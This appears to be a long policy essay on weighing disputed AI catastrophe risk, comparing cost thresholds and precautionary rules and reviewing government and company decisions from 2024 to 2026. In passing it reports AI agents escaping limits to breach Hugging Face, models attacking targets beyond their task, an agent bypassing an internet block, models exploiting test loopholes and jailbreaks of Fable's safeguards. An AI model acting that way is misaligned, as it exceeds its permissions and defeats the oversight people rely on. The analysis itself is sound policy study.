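Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a $1 trillion AI catastrophe over the next 20 years at 1%, and a pessimist puts it at 10%. The table gives invented figures for two measures.

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss averted | Threshold | Net benefit if the chance is 1% | Net benefit if it is 10% |
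|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and outside testing | $0.5 billion | 10% | 0.5% | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Licences for powerful models | $20 billion | 40% | 5% | −$16 billion | $20 billion |

Both experts should support reporting and testing, because both estimates are above 0.5%. They disagree about licences, because the threshold for licences lies between their estimates. Both would reject a $20 billion measure that prevented only 5% of the loss, because its threshold would be 40%. So even a tenfold disagreement about the risk matters only for some measures.

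A mistake about the share averted can matter as much. If licences averted 4% of the loss instead of 40%, the threshold for supporting them would be 50%, and the pessimist would oppose them too. The experts might settle more by studying how well licences work than by arguing further about the probability of catastrophe.

The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If a company paid the whole $0.5 billion for reporting and testing but would bear only a hundredth of the loss from a catastrophe, its threshold would be 50%, compared with 0.5% for society. This is a reason for governments not to leave such measures even to honest companies.

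### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is hard to use if nobody can justify a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the effects of each policy are as uncertain as the risk, and that a policy may make things worse. They also doubt that anyone can measure the harm done when people's freedom is restricted without a justification they could accept.

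These are serious objections to a precise calculation, but an official only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold for acting. If credible estimates run from 0.4% to 25%, nearly all of them support a measure with a threshold of 0.5%. They don't settle whether to adopt a measure with a threshold of 5%, because they fall on both sides of it.

People can rebuild after most disasters and correct the policy that failed, but not after extinction or a permanent loss of control. This is a reason to act at a lower probability than the formula gives. But some measures are also hard to reverse, so a licensing law that expires after three years needs less evidence than a permanent one.

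Measures can also create risks. Suppose licences drove out so many competitors that most businesses used the same AI model, and this added a 2% chance that attackers would find a flaw in it and cause a $500 billion failure. The extra expected loss of $10 billion would raise the threshold for licences from 5% to 7.5%. If the chance were 5%, the threshold would be above 11% and even the pessimist would oppose licences.

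Finally, a large enough loss can make almost any measure seem worthwhile. Jeffrey noticed this pattern in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward justifies belief in God. If a measure reduces the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, someone who counts 10 quadrillion possible future lives could say that it saves 10,000 lives on average. But nobody could show that the same measure doesn't increase the risk by one in a trillion. This objection applies to people who say the stakes are so high that the probability hardly matters, but not to AI experts' median estimates of 3% to 10%, which may be wrong but aren't tiny.

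### Other ways to decide

#### Precaution

Under the usual form of the precautionary principle, a lack of full proof doesn't justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. This rules out one bad argument for waiting, but it doesn't specify how much evidence officials need before they act. A stricter version requires the maker of a product to prove that it is safe. That can prevent disasters, but it can also cause deaths by delaying useful medicines.

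The most cautious approach, the minimax rule, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If licences made a catastrophe 40% smaller, this rule would favour them at any cost below $400 billion, even if the chance of catastrophe was one in a million. If they made a catastrophe 40% less likely but no smaller, the rule would reject them however little they cost, because the worst outcome would be the same loss plus the cost of the licences. Jeffrey accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when.

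#### Measures that work under every view

Officials can instead look for a measure that does acceptably whichever expert is right. Suppose they can adopt only one of the two measures in the table. Choosing reporting would leave them $10.5 billion worse off than licences if the pessimist is right, while choosing licences would leave them $16.5 billion worse off than reporting if the sceptic is right. Reporting is the safer choice on this comparison, and it brings a net benefit on either view.

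Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind, including early-warning systems, legal protection for researchers and transparency requirements for developers. But measures acceptable to everyone are often mild. In the example, reporting leaves 90% of the expected loss in place.

#### Waiting to learn

Waiting is sensible when research is likely to settle the question soon. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category, because research might show that the true risk is zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, because further observation is unlikely to settle how probable that is.

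Suppose an official thinks the sceptic and the pessimist are equally likely to be right, so her estimate is 5.5%. Introducing licences now would bring an average net benefit of $2 billion. If two years of research were certain to show which estimate was right, and the delay lost a tenth of the licences' benefit, waiting would bring an average net benefit of $8 billion, because she would pay for licences only if the pessimist was right.

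But if the research had less than a one-in-four chance of settling the question, she would do better to act at once. The 2023 adversarial collaboration suggests that research may have a low chance of settling the question of extinction risk, because answering one of its best cruxes would hardly have narrowed the gap between the two sides.

#### Commitments triggered by a test

People who disagree about a risk can agree in advance to act if a test gives a stated result. In a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw mentions such "if-then" commitments as a practical way to reduce serious failures. Sceptics may accept them because they think the result is unlikely. In the 2023 collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that, by 2030, testers would find AI able to copy itself and evade shutdown. By that estimate, a promise to introduce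 licences costing $20 billion after such a finding would have an expected cost of $200 million.

A commitment like this has to be hard to cancel, because the sceptics might not want to keep it. They said that this result would raise their estimate of extinction risk only to 1%. If they gave a similar estimate for the catastrophe in the example, they would still be below the 5% threshold and would oppose the licences just as they became due.

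The test also has to work. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers can promise to act unless tests rule a danger out, instead of only when tests find one, and several did so for biological weapons in 2025. This approach misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms, so choosing between the two triggers is another case of inductive risk.

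### The evidence dilemma

The two international assessments of 2026 describe the evidence dilemma differently. Bengio and colleagues warn against acting too late, but also against acting too early, which may entrench measures that don't work. The United Nations statement on its panel's report mentions only the danger of delay, which is that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. In the same statement, António Guterres says that the consequences of waiting are getting worse.

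The one-sided version doesn't show which action's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, though it sounds like a case for acting now. Bengio's comment in the statement that science can't guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm doesn't show this either. His comment is true, but science can't give such a guarantee for any powerful technology.

The dilemma is also less severe for some measures than for others. A government loses little by requiring incident reports too early, and the reports give it better evidence for its next decision. It could lose a great deal by banning a kind of model too early or too late. Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor helped write the report by Bengio and colleagues, yet each has argued for a different response to the dilemma.

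### The case for evidence-based AI policy

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and 19 co-authors argued that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. In an earlier 2024 version, Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, wrote that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. They called for research on the marginal risk of AI and for a blueprint matching policies to different conditions, which would work rather like a set of triggered commitments.

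A government that restricts AI on weak evidence may impose large costs and still miss the real danger. If it later has to withdraw the rule, it will have a harder time winning support for the next one.

Under the formula, a more expensive measure needs a higher probability, but the size of the loss matters just as much. The licences in the example need a 5% probability if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, but only 0.5% if it would cost $10 trillion. The weakest premise is therefore that the standard of evidence should rise with the size of the commitment alone. The evidence may also arrive too late to describe current models, as it did in the laboratory trial of novices.

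### The warning about delay

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that policy needs evidence but warn that demands for it can serve as an excuse for delay. They compare recent arguments against AI regulation with a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change. In each case, the argument was that the evidence was too weak to justify action. Casper and colleagues also say that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties it didn't disclose. The article later carried a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

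One argument against requiring strong evidence before regulating AI is that the available evidence is biased. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Companies also have a reason not to record dangers they notice, because lawyers can use the records against them in court. If governments won't regulate without strong evidence, a company can protect itself from regulation by not looking for any.

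Casper and colleagues therefore separate rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is the first kind and requiring nutrition labels is the second. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they see it as a reason to require registration, risk assessments and incident reports now. They list 15 regulatory goals of this kind.

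Some people object that these rules would be a burden and would lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that major developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. This is a fair reply to the worry about stricter rules, since a government that refuses to collect information can't make a better decision later.

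Their weakest premise is that the harm from unnecessary paperwork under such rules is "practically negligible". That may be true of a registration form but is less likely for an independent assessment of every powerful model. Reports also have no value unless someone reads them and might change a decision because of them. An agency with 15 sets of documents and no staff to check them could give the public false confidence.

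Their historical examples are also one-sided, because in each case the people who warned of danger turned out to be right. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), by Kapoor and Narayanan, describes a case in which asking for more evidence would have been good advice. The American government restricted encryption software in the 1990s because it feared that criminals would use the software to hide their messages. Courts and later officials removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

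### Resilience instead of drastic restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing to limit harm, whatever its source. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands by requiring licences or banning open models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and that training costs keep falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh controls. If everyone relied on a few companies, one leak or security flaw could also defeat the policy.

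Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) respond to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026). By their account, he thinks AI justifies extraordinary government action because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens companies that didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, and they argue that more extraordinary interventions need stronger justification.

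Officials could guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying experts to look for gaps in these defences. They could improve computer security by helping schools, hospitals and power companies find and fix flaws. These measures would be useful even if AI turned out to add little danger, so officials could adopt them without settling the dispute about AI's marginal risk.

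One weak premise is that governments will build these defences in time. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in resilience, and they blame slow, complicated policymaking in the United States. They also accept that restricting access to advanced AI may help briefly, but think open models will catch up within months. Those months could still be valuable. If defenders could fix a tenth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, a six-month delay would let them fix 47% of the systems that were vulnerable at the start. Combining temporary restriction with resilience would then work better than either alone.

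Resilience also assumes that people survive the first disaster and can recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an unrecoverable loss of control very unlikely, partly because they expect organisations not to trust an AI system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less critical work. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was far from catastrophic, but it weakens this argument because AI agents carried it out during a test, before anyone had decided to trust them.

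The forum post *AI is not normal technology* disputes another premise, that AI will resemble earlier technologies if its effects arrive gradually. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because defenders will need to keep up with increasingly capable attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's support for open models is harder to defend under uncertainty. They acknowledge that releasing them could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend proceeding cautiously while being ready to change course. But although a government could stop later releases, it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so this policy is safest while the models are too weak to cause a disaster.

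The three groups agree on much of what to do first. Bommasani and his co-authors called for incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group didn't say what regulators should do. Casper's group would make incident reports compulsory and protect whistleblowers, and Narayanan and Kapoor support both. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that they had still seen no concrete action from the federal government on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, even though people on both sides of the AI dispute support these measures.

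## What governments and companies did on disputed evidence

Governments and AI companies have acted several times since 2024 while experts still disagreed about the danger. They nearly always cited evidence, but it may not have changed their minds. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the sociologist Carol Weiss pointed out that people who have already taken a position often use research to argue for it.

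### How to tell whether evidence influenced a decision

The easiest way to check whether evidence influenced a decision is to compare their dates. Evidence can't have influenced a decision made before officials saw it, and it is an unlikely cause if they had known about it for months without acting. Publication dates can mislead, though, because officials may see a finding before the public does.

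Drafts of a bill are more informative. If legislators move a bill towards a report's recommendations soon after the report appears, the report probably influenced them, unless lobbyists were asking for the same change. Suppose drafts change this way in 60% of cases where a report influenced legislators and 15% of cases where it didn't. Someone who started with even odds would then put the chance of influence at 80%.

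Stated reasons are easy to give, so they are most useful when they conflict with what the decision-maker does next. It also helps to compare the decision with those of other people who had the same evidence. If they chose differently, the evidence alone can't explain the decision, and the difference may come from law, interests or values.

The table gives the results of these checks for the main cases. The checks test only whether the evidence influenced a decision, not whether the decision was good, since people can ignore the evidence and still decide well.

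| Decision | Date | Did evidence about the danger influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's governor vetoes a safety bill, SB 1047 | September 2024 | Probably very little |
| California adopts a milder law, SB 53 | September 2025 | Yes, it shaped the contents |
| An EU code names four risks that developers must assess | July 2025 | Partly; a legal definition mattered more |
| The US government bars foreigners from two Anthropic models | June 2026 | The cited finding doesn't explain it |
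| Six technology chiefs sign a White House accord | September 2026 | Indirectly at most |
| Anthropic and OpenAI add safeguards against biological weapons | May and July 2025 | Yes |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | February 2026 | No |
| OpenAI gives a model its top rating for cyber danger | September 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | August and September 2026 | Yes |
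| Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slowdown | September 2026 | Partly |

### California's veto and its later law

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to shut down models they controlled. They could have been liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

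Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause such harms, for example by shutting down the electric grid, and that large models could make this easier. Those attempts are evidence of motive, but they don't show how much AI would help. The controlled trials on biological weapons published by then had found little or no effect from AI.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it. Li had recently founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that was also fighting the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

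Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024) that rules for only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules to take account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Legal Dive reports that he also wrote that any Californian law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers are allowed to build unsafe systems, nobody can enforce limits on how people use them.

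Newsom's main objection, that small models may be dangerous too, was a reason for a law covering more models. Yet exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations as the bill he had vetoed and keeps its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Twelve days before the veto, he had told a business conference that he was worried about a chilling effect on the industry. That worry better explains both decisions, because SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for catastrophes or require them to be able to shut models down. The lack of firm evidence was probably not his main reason for the veto, though it gave him a respectable one.

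When Newsom announced the veto, he asked Li and other experts to help develop an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then head of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In their final report of June 2025, they recommended that developers publish more about their safety work, report incidents and allow outside checks. They also wrote that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks and loss of control had grown since their March draft. Li had opposed SB 1047, which makes this finding harder to dismiss as alarmism. Anthropic recruited Cuéllar as its chief global affairs officer after the report was published, so his hiring is not evidence that the company influenced it.

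Changes between drafts of SB 53 show that the experts' report influenced the bill. Early in 2025, Wiener's bill mainly contained protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing centre. In July, three weeks after the experts' final report, he added duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and said he was following their recommendations. The law Newsom signed allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Before it passed, however, legislators facing opposition removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, although the experts had favoured outside verification.

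New York's legislature passed a similar bill a few days before the Californian experts finished their report, so a state didn't need the report to arrive at this kind of law. The incidents of 2026 involved the largest developers, which supports Wiener's original choice of whom to regulate. None of the incidents seems to have caused damage on the scale that SB 1047's liability rules were meant to cover.

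### The European argument over which risks to name

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Independent experts, with Bengio among their chairs, wrote a voluntary code of practice for doing this. Much of the argument was about which risks every developer would have to examine.

The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination alongside dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In the third draft, in March 2025, the chairs of the drafting groups moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Digital rights groups and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested. Reporters Without Borders left the talks because it thought the chairs were neglecting threats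 to reliable information. Companies objected to other parts of the code. Meta refused to sign the final version, saying it went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The final code, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers must also look for other risks, including threats to fundamental rights.

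The legal definition explains this choice better than the strength of the evidence does. Under the Act, a systemic risk is one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and simple systems can discriminate too. Researchers have documented discrimination by AI systems many times, whereas experts disagree about whether a catastrophic loss of control is even plausible. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 between the second and third drafts, covered both bias and loss of control. The evidence may have helped to keep loss of control on the list, but it wasn't the reason for taking discrimination off.

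Later events support two of the four choices. In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, AI agents carried out a cyberattack after escaping the limits OpenAI had set. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models and order them to restrict or recall a model. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

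In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts who expected a restriction early cited the EU's new powers, while those who expected one later thought companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary. Two days after the survey closed, the US government restricted two models, but this didn't count as restricting a first release because Anthropic had already released them.

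### The order against two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

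#### The finding and the objections to it

The immediate trigger for the order to suspend access to Fable 5 was a warning from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. In *The week that changed AI*, Nolan (2026) traces the order to a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Amazon's researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards, and the model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had presented evidence only verbally.

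Anthropic disputed how much risk Fable added. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, even with Fable removed, attackers could still have used other models to get almost everything Amazon had found.

Anthropic had an interest in that answer, but outsiders gave it some support. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read Amazon's report, as saying it should never have led to export controls. More than 100 security specialists and technology leaders asked the government to lift the controls, according to LatestLY's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge Trump Administration To Lift Curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos 5*. They argued that the order took a useful tool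 away from defenders without doing much to stop attackers.

#### Why the government acted

Officials had begun to consider export controls weeks before Amazon's warning, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*. They had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. They said Anthropic took days to identify the additional recipients. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld a partner's name and said the government first threatened export controls on the day of the order.

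This account relies on anonymous sources, and Amazon's executive chairman owns the Washington Post, which first published it. But if the dates are right, Amazon's finding can't have been the original reason for the controls, though it may have settled the argument inside the government. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* cites a person who said Amazon was responding to officials' request for feedback. Those officials may have been looking for evidence because they were already worried.

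The two sides also disagreed about Anthropic's conduct. In three calls on the day of the order, officials failed to persuade Dario Amodei, its chief executive, to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official later blamed the company's "recklessness". Brown (2026), in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, suspected that the order was payback for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had then labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

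By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had reported, but the government didn't restrict it. Amazon's finding therefore doesn't explain why officials singled out Fable. Retaliation would explain the difference, but so would the unapproved recipients of Mythos, a problem that involved only Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newer GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so officials weren't worried about Anthropic alone.

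A ban on foreigners fits the worry about Chinese access better than the worry about weak safeguards, which an American criminal could also exploit. But the government used export law, which covers foreign access, and may have chosen it only because it was the quickest legal power to use.

#### Why the government reversed the order

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although the filter also stopped more harmless requests. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and to share information about attacks on its safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to these commitments.

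Business Pundit's *Last week Anthropic was a national security threat* gives more weight to a meeting between Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France. A week after the order, Trump was asked if Anthropic was a threat and answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." The technical case against the order had changed little, because Anthropic had already said on 12 June that other models could find the same flaws. The filter was new, but it addressed a weakness that Anthropic and several outsiders considered minor. Officials seem to have reversed the order mainly because they trusted the company more. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public, and open hostility with the government could have interfered with that (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

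The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious such a finding was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Testers would score a way around a model's safeguards by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. An agreed scale would make it easier to see whether a case had been decided on the evidence, but officials should be wary of one written mainly by the companies it applies to.

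### The White House accord and the new Congress

In late September 2026 Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and consists mostly of promises to have internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Evidence about AI's dangers may have contributed, but the public had known about the Hugging Face breach since July, and in mid-September Trump was still blaming opposition to AI on "very negative forces". The changes after that were mostly political. The heads of several AI companies had just asked for a slowdown, 64% of Americans in a September poll said AI was developing too fast, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. The accord also required little that the companies opposed. Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's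 chief executive, had already promised to admit outside evaluators.

In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, so the poll doesn't show that they were voting about catastrophic risk. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) says candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

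Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 31 and 11 Republicans. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts investigations before laws. Democratic committee leaders have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. If the companies agree, legislators will have better evidence for their next decisions.

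The main bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and accept independent checks. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would also replace state laws on frontier safety, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is now rewriting it. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would override only weaker state laws, extend incident reporting, and require audits when AI systems help build their successors.

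The summer's incidents could explain the stronger reporting rules, but the election result is a more likely cause of the change on state laws. The Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't accepted the changes by the end of November. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, while others want safety standards or a requirement that companies be able to switch their systems off.

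### Safeguards for dangers that companies couldn't rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards against biological weapons. The company said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took the same approach that July with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive proof that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

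Both decisions pass the test of timing, because each company published its risk categories before testing the model. Claude Sonnet 4 also provides an unusually good comparison for Anthropic's decision. Anthropic released it on the same day without the stricter safeguards, after its trial found less uplift from that model than from Opus 4. The results led the same people to treat the two models differently, though part of the difference in uplift may have been chance.

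The company was less strict about security. Eight days before the release, it narrowed its rules against model theft so that they no longer covered theft by employees with sophisticated access to its systems. This made the higher security standard easier to meet just before it took effect.

Critics saw the warnings as a business strategy. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to seek "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would burden its smaller competitors. A company can benefit from calling its product dangerously powerful. But the safeguards made the product more expensive to run and blocked some legitimate users, and Google reached a similar judgement about its own models that year. Later evidence hasn't settled whether the caution was necessary. The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices from AI, but it was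 too small to rule out that AI had doubled their success rate.

OpenAI used the same reasoning for hacking. In August 2026 it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", its highest danger level, and in September it decided that the model had (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Under OpenAI's rules, a model at that level needs safeguards even while in development, and the company paused internal work that didn't meet tighter controls. Two days after confirming the rating, it began to release Astra but reserved its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

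Independent tests later supported the caution. Britain's AI Security Institute ran an early version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The model attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Because ordinary users get a version with the filters on, these results are better evidence of the model's abilities and tendencies than of the danger to the public.

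### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop developing more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) describes the new policy, under which Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic had become more worried about its models since 2023, so new evidence about danger can't explain this change. The company argued that if one developer stops and its rivals carry on, the world may get equally powerful AI from less careful companies. That is a reasonable claim, but it also suited Anthropic commercially, and rivals can use it to justify never stopping. The promise was valuable because it committed Anthropic before the company knew how much a pause would cost, and Anthropic gave it up as competition raised that cost.

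### The pauses of 2026 and the call to "pace the frontier"

Six months later Anthropic paused some work anyway, shortly after finding that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and stopped riskier kinds of training for several weeks. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face breach, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month.

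OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent got round a block on internet access during training. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. The first account makes the evidence look more influential, because OpenAI would have acted within days of the incident. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in tests the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions.

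These decisions are among the clearest cases of evidence influencing companies. They followed particular findings, dealt with the kind of work that had gone wrong, and delayed products the companies wanted to sell. Outsiders still have to rely on the companies' own accounts of how much work stopped.

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is harder to judge. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He proposed outside evaluators inside companies, an agreement within the industry and global cooperation. Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed him, but TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that a Chinese government spokesperson accused the companies of "fearmongering", while Trump said that slowing down would let China catch up. John Strand, who owns a security company, had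 thought such calls "purely performative", but then decided their sincerity hardly mattered because neither country would slow down unless it believed the other would.

Some sceptics think talk of catastrophe is itself harmful. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, describes their argument that such talk distracts people from present harms and could lead to rules that favour the largest companies. LeCun considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger. A slowdown agreed by today's leaders in AI could also protect their lead, so this criticism deserves an answer even from people who think the risk is real.

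In 2025, Amodei had already put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, so the summer's incidents can't have given him his basic view of the risk. They better explain the timing of the call, since they may have convinced him that the danger was closer or that people would now listen. The essay also came days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn worldwide attention to the subject.

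Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems and to let them report on incidents and on whether it follows its own safety rules. This part of the plan will be easier to check. If the evaluators are free to publish what they find, a company that only wanted to look responsible would have less reason to invite them, because they could contradict it.

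Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had seen the same public reports and suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic also had internal records of what their agents had done, so evidence may still have influenced their decisions to pause, even though Zuckerberg reached a different conclusion.
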